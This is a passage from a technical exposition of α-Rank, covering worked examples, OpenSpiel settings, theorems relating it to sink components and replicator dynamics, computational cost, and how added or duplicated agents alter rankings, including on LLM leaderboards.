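The opposite replacements have probabilities below 10⁻²¹ and play no part. Multiplying by η = 1/2 gives the transition matrix.

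| Present state | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone uses A | 0.684 | 0.000 | 0.316 |
| everyone uses B | 0.432 | 0.568 | 0.000 |
| everyone uses C | 0.000 | 0.491 | 0.509 |

The population can only cycle from A to C to B and back to A, so it visits each state once per round. The share of time it spends in a state is therefore proportional to the average length of a visit, which is one over the rate of leaving. An average visit lasts 1/0.316 = 3.16 steps for A, 1/0.432 = 2.31 for B and 1/0.491 = 2.04 for C, or 7.51 in total. Dividing each length by the total gives frequencies of 0.421 for A, 0.308 for B and 0.271 for C.

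A ranks first because the agent that beats it does so by the smallest margin. A's 60% record against B shortens visits to B but doesn't directly affect how long visits to A last. In a three-way cycle like this one, α-Rank at moderate α favors agents that lose narrowly.

At α = 0.1, upsets are common and the shortcut no longer works, because the population can move round the cycle in either direction.

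| Takeover | Probability | Reverse takeover | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replaces B | 0.0313 | B replaces A | 0.0118 |
| B replaces C | 0.0453 | C replaces B | 0.0064 |
| C replaces A | 0.0253 | A replaces C | 0.0155 |

Fudenberg and Imhof's formula for three strategies applies here. A's frequency is proportional to the sum of three products, one for each way in which B and C can lead to A. Both may lead directly to A (0.0313 × 0.0155), C may lead to A through B (0.0453 × 0.0313), or B may lead to A through C (0.0064 × 0.0155). The sum is about 0.00200. The same calculation gives 0.00186 for B and 0.00103 for C, and dividing each by the total gives frequencies of 0.410, 0.380 and 0.210.

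### Choosing α

Since the scores depend on α, Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend sweeping over its values. The analyst starts with a small α, multiplies it repeatedly by a constant factor, and stops when the ranking no longer changes. They want a large α because the ranking then reflects which switches raise a player's payoff, the pattern their theory of sink components describes. The sweep only repeats the arithmetic on a finished table, so it takes little computation unless the number of profiles is very large.

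| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.339 | 0.344 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.290 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.421 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At α = 0.01, every takeover has a chance close to 2%, and the small differences add up across opponents. B ranks first, as it does by average win rate and by Elo. By α = 0.1, A ranks first. This reversal can't happen with only two agents, because the ratio of their frequencies is e^((m−1)αd), so the same agent always ranks first. A's lead is greatest near α = 1, where upsets have almost stopped but the size of each winning margin still has a large effect. As α rises further, all the winning takeovers become nearly certain, every visit lasts the same time on average, and the frequencies return to one third each.

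It is safer to continue the sweep until the frequencies settle than to stop once the order looks stable. The order is A, B, C at α = 0.1, 1 and 10, and A is still ahead by about 0.00001 at α = 100, but the limit is a three-way tie. An analyst who watched only the order would stop early and report A as the best agent.

No single value of α is large enough for every game, because α multiplies the payoffs. Recording win rates in percentage points instead of fractions makes every d a hundred times larger, so α = 0.1 then has the same effect as α = 10 did before. The effect of a given α also depends on the software. The ranking library scorio compares agents by their average payoffs against the whole population, so the gain for A over B is about 0.1 instead of 0.2, and its default of α = 1 selects about half as strongly as α = 1 in the original method. With this default, scorio gives 0.546, 0.298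 and 0.156 on the running example, with A clearly first. A published α-Rank score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of α and the version of the model.

Computer arithmetic limits how large α can be. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022), which deals with games whose payoffs are uncertain, describes the usual practice as finding the largest α at which the chain is still connected in the computer's arithmetic. In the concert game with m = 50 and α = 8, the chance that a population abandons a concert both friends attend is at most about 10⁻³⁴⁰, which is smaller than the smallest positive number double-precision arithmetic can store. The computer rounds it to zero, so the chain can never leave either shared concert and no longer has a unique stationary distribution. The running example doesn't have this problem at any α because the winning switches alone connect all three agents.

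### Infinite α and the OpenSpiel library

Analysts can also skip the sweep by taking the limit first. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* defines the ranking as the stationary distribution as α goes to infinity. The fixation probability then depends only on the sign of d, and is 1 for a gain, 0 for a loss and 1/m for a tie. Rowland and colleagues note that, because the zeros may disconnect the chain, analysts use either a large finite α or a slightly altered infinite-α matrix.

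*OpenSpiel* (2019) introduced OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms that offers both. Its documentation shows α-Rank running on ordinary and heuristic payoff tables. A helper function checks whether a two-player game is symmetric and, if so, selects the single-population version. The main function, `alpharank.compute`, uses m = 50 and α = 100 by default, and `sweep_pi_vs_alpha` runs the sweep and plots the frequencies.

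Setting `use_inf_alpha=True` in `alpharank.compute` selects the infinite-α version. The parameter `inf_alpha_eps` (ε, default 0.01) adds a little noise to keep the chain connected. A switch has probability η(1 − ε) if it raises the payoff, ηε if it lowers the payoff, and η/2 if the payoffs are equal.

For the running example, this gives each agent exactly one third, since the noise affects them all equally. If A beat C as well as B, A would get 100% in the true limit. OpenSpiel's default would instead give A 98.0%, B 1.5% and C 0.5%, and a smaller ε would bring these closer to the limit.

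Ties make a larger difference. Suppose that C tied with A instead of beating it. In the original model with m = 50, a population using A could then switch only to C, and each attempt would succeed one time in 50, so the population would use A 96% of the time. With OpenSpiel's infinite-α option, switches between tied strategies succeed half the time, and A's share falls to 59%. Exact ties are unusual in win rates averaged over hundreds of games with random elements, but they are common when deterministic programs replay the same game or two agents behave identically.

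### Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors

The tie in the limit also occurs in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal stakes that Omidshafiei and colleagues examine. Rock wins 1 from Scissors, Paper wins 0.5 from Rock, and Scissors wins only 0.1 from Paper. The Nash equilibrium probabilities are 1/16 for Rock, 5/8 for Paper and 5/16 for Scissors. At large α, α-Rank gives each strategy one third.

At intermediate values of α, Paper is the most common strategy because Scissors gains little by beating it. With m = 50 and α = 1, the frequencies are about 0.19 for Rock, 0.67 for Paper and 0.14 for Scissors. In the limit of infinite α, the frequencies no longer depend on the sizes of the payoffs, only on the fact that each strategy loses to exactly one other.

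Omidshafiei and colleagues intend this result. In their view, an equilibrium prescribes how rational players should mix their strategies, whereas α-Rank describes which strategies survive when populations imitate success. A rare newcomer can completely displace any of the three strategies, so all three get the same rank. These scores are a poor guide to how to play, though. Somebody who chose each throw one third of the time would lose an average of about 0.17 per game to an opponent who always played Rock, because Scissors would lose 1, Paper would win only 0.5 and Rock would tie.

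Omidshafiei and colleagues also interpret a score as a measure of how well an agent resists displacement by newcomers, as do Koliou and Vouros. This is accurate for a three-way cycle at large α, because the population visits each state equally often and only the length of the visits can differ. In general, a state's score also depends on how often the population enters it.

Suppose the running example had a fourth agent, E, that beats B and C but loses to A. A and E would then each lose to exactly one agent, so in the infinite-α regime the population would leave them at the same rate. Balancing the flows into and out of each agent shows that the population would spend 40% of its time at A, 30% at E, 20% at C and 10% at B. A scores higher than E only because the population switches to it more often.

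## What has been proved about α-Rank

Omidshafiei and colleagues favour the infinite-α limit because they can prove its connection to a standard model of evolving populations. Later work strengthened the connection but disproved a conjecture that would have made it exact.

### The response graph and its sinks

The *response graph* of a game has one node for each strategy profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if they differ in a single player's strategy and that player's payoff is at least as high in the second. If the two payoffs are equal, arrows run in both directions.

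A *sink component* is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. A random walk along the arrows eventually enters a sink component and stays there. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Goemans and co-authors, who called it "sink equilibria". A *Markov-Conley chain* is a random walk on one sink component. Switches that raise a payoff all have the same probability, switches between equal payoffs have a smaller one, and otherwise the walk stays where it is.

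In the single-population version of the running example, arrows run from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so all three agents form one sink. With two populations, the nine profiles also form one sink. If A beat C as well as B, A would be the only sink.

A sink with only one profile is always a Nash equilibrium, because any player who switched strategies would get a lower payoff. The converse can fail when payoffs tie. Hakim and colleagues construct a game with a pure-strategy equilibrium that lies outside every sink. A player can switch away from it without lowering their own payoff, and no path of arrows then leads back. In the limit, α-Rank would give this equilibrium a score of zero.

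The single-population version always has exactly one sink, because an arrow joins any two agents in at least one direction. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) proves that a two-player zero-sum game also has only one, which covers ordinary tables of win rates. Several sinks can therefore arise only in the multi-population version, when there are at least three players or the payoffs are not zero-sum.

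### Two theorems about the Markov chain

The first theorem in the 2019 paper establishes that, at any finite α, the Markov chain has a unique stationary distribution, on which α-Rank's scores are based. The long-run frequencies therefore don't depend on the starting profile, although at large α the chain may take an extremely long time to approach them.

The second theorem states that, as α grows, α-Rank's chain inside each sink approaches a Markov-Conley chain, in which a switch to an equally good strategy is 1/m times as likely as a switch to a better one. The share of long-run time that α-Rank's chain spends outside the sinks falls to zero.

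Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change this limiting chain. Omidshafiei and colleagues regard that as an advantage, and it is one when the players' payoffs are in different units. The theorem also determines the limiting scores if there is only one sink, but if there are several, it doesn't determine how much time the chain spends in each.

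### The link to replicator dynamics

The *replicator dynamics* describe infinitely large populations in which successful strategies spread. If x is the share of a population that uses a strategy, the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff).

Suppose half of a single population uses agent A from the running example and half uses B. A wins 55% of its games on average and B wins 45%, so A's share initially grows at 5% per unit of time and B's shrinks at the same rate. Multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm, becomes the replicator dynamics when its steps are very small, so the dynamics are relevant to learning as well as to biology.

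Under the replicator dynamics, when there are only two strategies and one earns d more than the other, the better strategy's share x grows at the rate x(1 − x)d. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that a takeover in their model, with a very large population, follows the same equation with tanh(αd/2) in place of d. The two models therefore always move in the same direction, though at different speeds. With more strategies, or several populations changing at once, the comparison is harder because the replicator dynamics can cycle or behave chaotically.

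Omidshafiei and colleagues describe where such a process ends up using a concept from the mathematician Charles Conley, which they explain with a story. Alice simulates the dynamics on a computer that makes small rounding errors, and Bob secretly chooses the errors. A point is *chain recurrent* if Bob can always bring Alice back to it, however small his errors must be and however long he must wait between them. Two such points belong to the same *chain component* if he can lead her from each to the other. A chain component is a *sink* if he can't lead her from it to any other component.

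In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The replicator dynamics circle around the point where both players choose heads and tails equally often. Small nudges can move the state from one orbit to the next, so the entire space is one chain component. A game where two players only want to make the same choice has five chain components, each a single point: the four pure profiles and a mixed equilibrium. Only the two profiles in which the players agree are sinks.

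The third theorem states that every *asymptotically stable* sink chain component contains at least one sink component of the response graph. A chain component is asymptotically stable if paths that start near it stay close and converge to it. Each sink component of the response graph lies in exactly one chain component.

The proof uses the fact that, after a change of variables, the replicator dynamics preserve volume among fully mixed profiles. A set that attracts everything near it would shrink that volume, so it must include some profiles in which at least one strategy has died out. Repeating the argument with the remaining strategies eventually leads to a pure profile. From there, a chain can follow any arrow of the response graph, because a small jump introduces a tiny share of the better strategy and the dynamics then make it grow. If the payoffs are equal, the chain crosses in many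 small jumps. The chain component therefore contains everything the arrows lead to, including a whole sink component.

Biggar and Shames noticed that this theorem would hold even if no asymptotically stable sink chain component existed. They addressed this by proving that the replicator dynamics always have sink chain components and that each component contains a sink of the response graph, whether or not the component is asymptotically stable. In their view, α-Rank is a valid ranking method only if the graph's sinks are a good substitute for the sinks of the dynamics.

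### What does not follow

Biggar and Shames conjectured that the two kinds of sink always match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disprove this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. They work with *attractors*, the smallest sets that draw in everything that starts nearby.

The three-player counterexample is built around a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Everyone receives 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0), any player gains by switching to 1, which leads to a profile such as (1, 0, 0). Any further switch from there lowers the payoff to 0, so the arrows never lead from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

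In the replicator dynamics, all three populations change at once. If a share w of each population chooses 1, the advantage of 1 over 0 is

(1 − w)² − 2w(1 − w) + w² = (1 − 2w)²,

which is never negative. Starting just above zero, w rises towards one half, where it stalls, and the slightest push beyond that point carries it on to 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this game in a larger one so that (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) belong to different sinks of the response graph. Any attractor that contains the first sink must also contain the second, so the two sinks can't correspond to two attractors. α-Rank misses the route between them because it changes one population at a time.

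This construction fails with two players, but Biggar and Papadimitriou find a more elaborate two-player counterexample. They also give a condition under which a sink in a two-player game corresponds exactly to an attractor. It covers every case where two strategies for each player give four profiles, exactly three of which belong to the sink. For the profile diagonally opposite the one outside the sink, the players' gains from switching into it must at least balance their gains from switching out of it. Two-player zero-sum games always meet this condition, so the correspondence holds for a two-player table of win rates. In other games, the condition depends on the sizes of the payoff differences, which the infinite-α limit discards.

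A strategy in a sink can die out even when the sinks and attractors match. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an example in which the attractor is the whole game, but one strategy dies out from every starting point where all strategies are present. The following game has the same property. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
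| D | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The column player always earns 1 more with M than with R, so in the replicator dynamics R disappears whenever M is present at the start. But if the row player uses U, switching from L to R raises the column player's payoff, and α-Rank's populations can make that switch. All six profiles lie in one sink, and balancing the flows at infinite α shows that R is played 3/28 of the time in the long run, or about 11%. An agent can therefore have a positive score in the limit and still die out under the replicator dynamics.

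The most important gap for a ranking is that none of the theorems establishes that the time shares inside a sink match the time the replicator dynamics spend near each profile. If a game has only one sink, these shares determine the entire order. Hakim and colleagues list a version of this question as open. They also use a different random walk on the response graph, in which the probability of a switch is proportional to the payoff gained, and derive it from replicator dynamics with vanishing noise. In the two-population version of the running example, α-Rank's equal probabilities give each agent one third of the time. Probabilities proportional to the gains give A and B 6/17 each and C 5/17, which puts C last instead of tied with the others.

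### How the results compare with Nash equilibrium

α-Rank and Nash equilibrium agree most closely in *potential games*, where a single quantity rises whenever any player switches to its own advantage. A team game in which all players receive the same payoff is one example. Every sequence of improving switches in such a game must end, and it ends at an equilibrium in pure strategies. Apart from complications with ties, the sinks are exactly these equilibria.

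Nash equilibrium and α-Rank differ when there are cycles. The running example's equilibrium is 4/7 A, 1/7 B and 2/7 C, while α-Rank's limit is one third each. If C won 51% of its games against A instead of 55%, the equilibrium would change to about 65% A, 3% B and 32% C, but α-Rank's limit would stay the same.

Omidshafiei and colleagues argue that their ranking describes behaviour instead of prescribing it, and they point out that an equilibrium may be unstable. For instance, when two players only want to make the same choice, even the slightest disturbance moves the replicator dynamics away from the mixed equilibrium. Hakim and colleagues also cite a proof that, for some games, no dynamics can have the equilibria as resting points and also lead to them from every starting point. If learning agents don't generally settle at an equilibrium, there is a reason to study what they do instead.

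The objection is that a description of imitating populations should take some account of how much there is to gain. In the limit, an agent that wins 50.1% of its games against another counts the same as one that wins them all. If C's win rate against A fell from 50.1% to 49.9%, A's limiting score would jump from one third to 1. The equilibrium weight on A would also jump, from 66% to 100%, but either equilibrium would be nearly unbeatable both before and after the change. By contrast, an even mixture of the three agents, which matches α-Rank's limiting scores before the change, loses 53% of its games to B.

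The objection is reasonable even by α-Rank's own standards, because the replicator dynamics depend on the sizes of payoffs. With a moderate α, the ranking again depends on those sizes, but the theorems don't establish which moderate value to use.

### Several sinks and two different limits

With several sinks, "the limit of large α" is ambiguous, because the two procedures that Rowland and colleagues describe can give different rankings. One raises a finite α until the frequencies settle, and the other perturbs the infinite-α matrix.

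Suppose two players each choose X or Y. Each receives 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and 0 if their choices differ. The response graph has two sinks, (X, X) and (Y, Y).

Start with finite α. A player who leaves (X, X) loses 2 and a player who returns to it gains 2. By the fixation formula, a takeover that gains d is e^((m−1)αd) times as likely as its reverse. In the long run, switches in the two directions between neighbouring profiles balance in this game, so

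- π(X, X) / π(X, Y) = e^(2(m−1)α)
- π(Y, Y) / π(X, Y) = e^((m−1)α).

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives π(X, X) / π(Y, Y) = e^((m−1)α). With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the process spends 99.3% of its time at (X, X) and 0.7% at (Y, Y). As α grows, the share of (X, X) approaches 100%.

Now set α to infinity and use OpenSpiel's perturbation. With η = 1/2, each switch that raises a payoff has probability (1 − ε)/2 and each switch that lowers one has probability ε/2. The sizes 2 and 1 no longer appear anywhere, so (X, X) and (Y, Y) must have equal frequencies. Balancing the switches gives

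π(X, X) × ε = π(X, Y) × (1 − ε).

Since the four frequencies add up to 1, each sink has frequency (1 − ε)/2 and each mismatched profile has frequency ε/2. As ε approaches zero, the frequencies of (X, X) and (Y, Y) each approach one half.

In both procedures, the chance of leaving a sink keeps shrinking. At finite α, the chance of leaving (X, X) shrinks much faster than the chance of leaving (Y, Y), but equal perturbations remove that difference. The problem doesn't appear in the concert game because its two sinks are equally hard to leave, so both procedures give each sink one half. OpenSpiel's documentation advises using an α high enough for the ranking to correspond to the Markov-Conley chains, but in a game with several sinks that isn't enough to determine the ranking.

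The finite-α answer looks more sensible here because it favours the outcome with the higher payoff for everybody, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who switches when both are hunting stag loses 1, whereas a player who switches when both are hunting hare loses 3. As α grows, the share of time that both spend hunting hare therefore approaches 1, although both would get more from hunting stag together.

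Omidshafiei and colleagues acknowledge that a game may have several Markov-Conley chains and introduce finite α to choose among them. Their example is the coordination game, which has two chains by their definition, although they say it has five. It cannot have five, because each chain is defined on its own sink component, which is a set of pure profiles, and the game has only four pure profiles. Five is the number of chain components in the replicator dynamics, including the mixed equilibrium.

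Hakim and colleagues start from a probability distribution over profiles and calculate how likely the process is to end in each sink, rather than choosing a single long-run answer. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, their random walk goes from a mismatched profile to (X, X) with probability 2/3 and to (Y, Y) with probability 1/3. If all four profiles are equally likely at the start, the process ends at (X, X) with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 58%, and at (Y, Y) with probability of about 42%. This method takes the sizes of the payoffs into account and makes the dependence on the starting point explicit, but the analyst has to justify a starting distribution.

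### The dispute over computing cost

Omidshafiei and colleagues call α-Rank tractable because its running time is at most proportional to the cube of the number of profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *αα-Rank*, object that the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with four agents each have 1,048,576 profiles, whose cube is about 10¹⁸.

The disagreement is about whether the input is the finished payoff table or only the list of agents for each player. α-Rank runs in time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table is exponentially larger than the list of agents. Yang and colleagues compare treating the table as the input to calling the travelling salesman problem easy because a computer can quickly find the shortest route in a list of all possible routes, when the hard part is making that list.

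Each side's claim is correct for the input it assumes. The usual hardness results for Nash equilibrium also take the payoff table as given, so α-Rank does have an advantage over computing equilibria of general-sum games, but that advantage doesn't make a game with 20 players manageable. Hakim and colleagues cite methods that find a stationary distribution in time almost proportional to the number of arrows, so the cubic bound isn't the main obstacle. They also show how to find all the sinks in nearly linear time. For each player and each combination of the others' choices, they sort the player's payoffs and keep only the arrows between neighbours in that order, which preserves every route.

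Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile from the list of agents is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They see no way to check a proposed answer without solving the whole problem, but this isn't a proof. A related result covers *graphical games*, where each player's payoff depends on only some of the others and a short description replaces the full table. According to Hakim and colleagues, finding the sinks in these games is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe to be harder still.

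Yang and colleagues also estimate that building the transition matrix for about 20 players with eight agents each would cost about a trillion dollars. Their own operation count and hardware prices give only about $72,000 for 20 players, and reach a trillion at 28. The 20-player case is infeasible anyway, because the matrix would have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ non-zero entries and take up more than a billion terabytes. Their estimate of $207 million to obtain the payoffs for a set of Go programs includes the computation used to train the networks, so it overstates the cost of a ranking for an analyst who already has finished agents.

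αα-Rank avoids storing the chain's transition matrix. One step of the chain leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so the algorithm starts with a guess at that distribution and adjusts it to reduce how much a step changes it. Each adjustment uses the transitions for one randomly chosen profile, and the algorithm can stop once the remaining error is small enough. The distribution still has one entry per profile, so a second version, αα-Oracle, starts with a few agents per player. It finds the top-ranked profile, adds each player's best reply to that profile, and repeats until no new agents appear.

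On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, αα-Rank was about 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel's implementation and used half the memory. In a simulation of five cars with five driving styles each (3,125 profiles), both versions found the known best profile, in which all five drivers are rational, and needed about 10,000 times fewer iterations than a standard method.

The largest test used a physics model of 25 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and rewarded for pointing the same way as its neighbours. This game has 2²⁵ profiles (about 33 million), too many for ordinary α-Rank on the computer used, so the researchers compared αα-Oracle's top profile with a standard physics simulation. In both, the magnets' alignment broke down at the same temperature.

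These results show that the method can find a good top profile in some very large games, but not that it gets the full list of scores right. Yang and colleagues don't prove that αα-Oracle converges, and in the worst case the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of players.

Stopping early is also risky when there are several sinks. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, with m = 50 and α = 0.1, suppose the algorithm's current estimate is that the chain spends half its time at (X, X) and half at (Y, Y). One step of the chain changes each entry of this estimate by at most 0.0004, so it looks almost stationary, although the true shares are 99.3% and 0.7%.

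## How the choice of strategies changes the ranking: small constructed games

The theorems about α-Rank assume a fixed payoff table, but an analyst has to choose which agents go into it. Games with three or four agents show exactly how this choice affects the scores. These examples use the single-population version in the infinite-α regime, where a population switches only to agents that beat its current one, and without ties every such switch is equally likely.

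### Adding agents one at a time

In a game with only A and B from the running example, A beats B, so a population that uses B eventually switches to A and never switches back. A's frequency is 1 and B's is 0. Adding C, which beats A and loses to B, creates a cycle in which each agent has a frequency of one third. B moves from last place to a tie for first, although it still loses to A.

Next, add an agent D that beats A and loses to B and C. (It isn't the D that illustrated regret.) A population can now leave A for C or D, B for A, C for B, and D for B or C. In the long run, the flow out of each agent equals the flow into it. If a, b, c and d are the four frequencies, the balance equations are

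- for A, 2a = b
- for B, b = c + d
- for C, c = a + d
- for D, 2d = a.

The equation for D gives a = 2d, so b = 4d and c = 3d. The frequencies add up to 1, so they are 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D.

B's score is now twice A's, although A still beats B in 60% of their games. D gives the population a second way to leave A, and half of the populations that leave D go straight to B.

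The same reversal happens at moderate α. Suppose D's one win and two losses are all by 60% to 40%. At α = 10, with a population of 50, A leads the three-agent game, but when D is added, B leads with 0.401, followed by C with 0.251, A with 0.232 and D with 0.116.

### Which newcomers matter

If no two agents tie, a new agent changes the existing frequencies if and only if it beats at least one member of the current sink component, the set of agents that a population can't leave once it enters.

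To prove this, suppose first that the newcomer loses to every member of the sink. A population inside the sink then never switches to the newcomer, so the newcomer's frequency is zero. The switches among the members are the same as before. The longer list of agents lowers η, but lowering η doesn't affect the long-run shares.

Now suppose the newcomer beats some member of the sink, so a population can get from the sink to the newcomer. If no agent beats the newcomer, the population never leaves it, and the newcomer's frequency is 1. If some agent beats it, the population can switch to that agent, return to the old sink, and later reach the newcomer again. The newcomer then belongs to an enlarged sink and has a positive frequency, which reduces the other agents' combined frequency.

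Adding weak agents therefore doesn't change the frequencies of the strong ones. A hundred agents that lose to A, B and C would leave each of the three at one third. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* uses a similar example, in which two strong agents win every game against two weak ones. The better strong agent has a frequency of 1, whichever weak agent is better. This is an advantage over Elo. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that somebody can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding many copies of an agent that it beats. With α-Rank, this doesn't work if the beaten agent is outside the sink.

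At the other extreme, an agent that beats every other agent gets all the frequency, even if it wins only 51% of its games against each opponent.

A newcomer can also raise another agent's score from zero. If an agent outside the sink beats a newcomer that enters the sink, the outsider enters too, which is how B recovered when C joined. Omidshafiei and colleagues saw this when they ranked snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero from different stages of its training. As they added later snapshots, some less-trained ones that had dropped to zero regained a positive score, in some cases more than once.

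Any agent that comes first in this kind of calculation beats at least half of the other agents. An older name for the agents that come first is the *Markov set*, which *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) lists among the standard ways to choose winners from pairwise results. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (2015) proves that every member beats at least half of the others, and this also follows from the balance equations. Suppose the top agent has frequency p, beats w agents and loses to l. The flow out of it is l × p. The flow into it is the sum of the frequencies of the w agents it beats. None of these frequencies exceeds p, so the flow in is at most w × p. The two flows are equal, so l can't be larger than w.

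In the four-agent game, B meets this condition by beating C and D. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the analyst chooses which other agents are in the game.

The newcomer rule can fail when there are ties or several populations. A newcomer that only ties with a member of the sink can still join the sink, because α-Rank allows switches between equally good agents. With several populations, a newcomer can create a second sink even if no player gains by leaving the first. In the concert game, suppose that both friends can initially choose only Bach, and then Stravinsky becomes available to both. Neither friend gains by switching alone, but as α grows, the share of long-run time spent in the profile where both choose Stravinsky approaches half.

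### Entering the same agent twice

A strategy set can easily include copies of the same strategy. An analyst may save a network twice in an hour of training, or give one language model two prompts that lead to the same play. Entering A twice in the three-agent game shows the effect.

Each copy of A beats B, loses to C and ties with the other copy. By symmetry, the copies have the same frequency, a, so switches between them cancel out, regardless of the probability the software assigns to ties. Let b and c be the frequencies of B and C. Apart from switches between copies, a population enters each copy only from B and leaves it only for C, so a = b. A population enters B only from C and can leave it for either copy, so 2b = c. The frequencies are therefore 0.2 for each copy of A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

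C, which beats A, has moved from a three-way tie to clear first place. The model picks each newcomer's agent at random from the list, so a population that uses B now encounters users of A twice as often and leaves B twice as fast.

With k copies of A, the equations are a = b for each copy and kb = c. The total is then (2k + 1)b = 1, so

- all the copies of A together have k/(2k + 1)
- C has k/(2k + 1)
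- B has 1/(2k + 1).

| Copies of A | Each copy | All copies | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.429 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.476 |

Since the cycle is symmetric in this limit, entering B twice puts A first, and entering C twice puts B first. Anyone who can enter one duplicate can therefore choose the winner. At α = 10, adding a copy of A moves C from last place to first: C scores 0.320, each copy of A scores 0.249, and B scores 0.182.

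In practice, most duplicates are only approximate. Suppose the second version of A beats the original in 51% of games but has the same wins and losses against B and C. The original's frequency falls to 0.1 and the new version's rises to 0.3, while B stays at 0.2 and C at 0.4. In general, when strategies have the same wins and losses against all others, the results among them affect only how they split their total frequency. With a limited number of simulated games, chance may decide which version gets the larger share.

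*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested how near-copies affect methods that rank agents across many tasks. The test started with eight agents and added eight near-copies, each placed directly above or below its original in every task's ranking. The methods' ranking errors generally rose. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of near-copies from the effect of ranking 16 agents instead of eight, so some of the increase may have come from the larger number of agents.

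### Ratings that ignore copies

Elo has the same weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of games. All three are rated 0, but adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to +63. α-Rank would also put B first.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating *clone invariant* if adding a copy of a strategy leaves every existing rating unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. α-Rank scores can't satisfy this definition because they always sum to 1. If A, B and C have one third each, a copy of A can't also have a third. α-Rank also fails the weaker requirement that A and its copy split A's original third while B and C keep theirs.

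The running example's equilibrium (4/7 A, 1/7 B and 2/7 C) passes it. If somebody enters A twice, an opponent's results against the mixture depend only on the total probability of the two copies, so any division of the 4/7 is an equilibrium. Nash averaging selects the equilibrium with the highest *entropy*, which means the most even one, and so gives 2/7 to each copy. B and C keep their shares. (Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds instead of win rates, which changes the numbers slightly but not the argument.)

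Even here, ranking agents by their equilibrium probabilities would be a mistake, since A has dropped from first place to a tie with C by that measure. Nash averaging instead ranks agents by their results against the equilibrium mixture, so all three remain tied.

Balduzzi and colleagues state as a theorem that Nash averaging is invariant to copies, but this can fail when a game has several equilibria. Suppose that A and B tie with each other, and that C loses to A in 60% of games and to B in 80%. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and the most even one gives each of them one half. C's rating is its win rate against that mixture, 30%. If A enters twice, the most even equilibrium gives one third to each copy and one third to B, which raises C's rating to 33.3%. The published proof shows that copying preserves the equilibria, but not that it preserves the choice of the most even one.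 The problem doesn't arise when the equilibrium is unique, as in the running example.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary entropy with *affinity entropy* so that copying a strategy does not give it more probability. If a player has a strategy X and ten copies of Y, ordinary entropy is highest when the copies of Y get 10/11 of the probability. Affinity entropy treats strategies as the same to the extent that they earn the same payoffs, so it is highest when X gets one half and the copies of Y share the other half. The method uses affinity entropy to select an equilibrium, then rates each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. It also works for general-sum games with more than two players.

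They apply it to leaderboards on which users submit prompts and language models compete to give the better answer. An Elo rating reflects average performance, so it depends on which kinds of prompt are common. In their simulation, every model has a level in each of several skills, and every prompt gives each skill a weight. A model's payoff against a rival is the weighted difference between their skill levels. In each round, a developer adds a new model built from random improvements and selected for the highest rating.

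Over 32 trials with Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialized in the skills that were over-represented in the initial prompts. The trend was stronger when each round also added the prompt that best separated the existing models on average. With equilibrium ratings, the models and prompts stayed spread across the skills. The simulation assumes that skills are independent and payoffs add up, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure the strength of the effect on real leaderboards.

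Liu and colleagues also tested real answers from 17 language models from 2024 to 500 prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They treated the evaluation as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third is rewarded for choosing prompts that separate those models. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Gemini's Elo rank fell sharply with 250 extra prompts, but the equilibrium ratings kept it in first place even with 500.

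Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may have favored its own answers. That casts doubt on Gemini's first place but hardly affects the comparison of rankings before and after the copying, because both used the same judgments. The mathematics guarantees that the rankings are stable under exact copies, so the test mainly confirms that the computation works at this scale. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, but the rankings changed only gradually when the researchers tried them.

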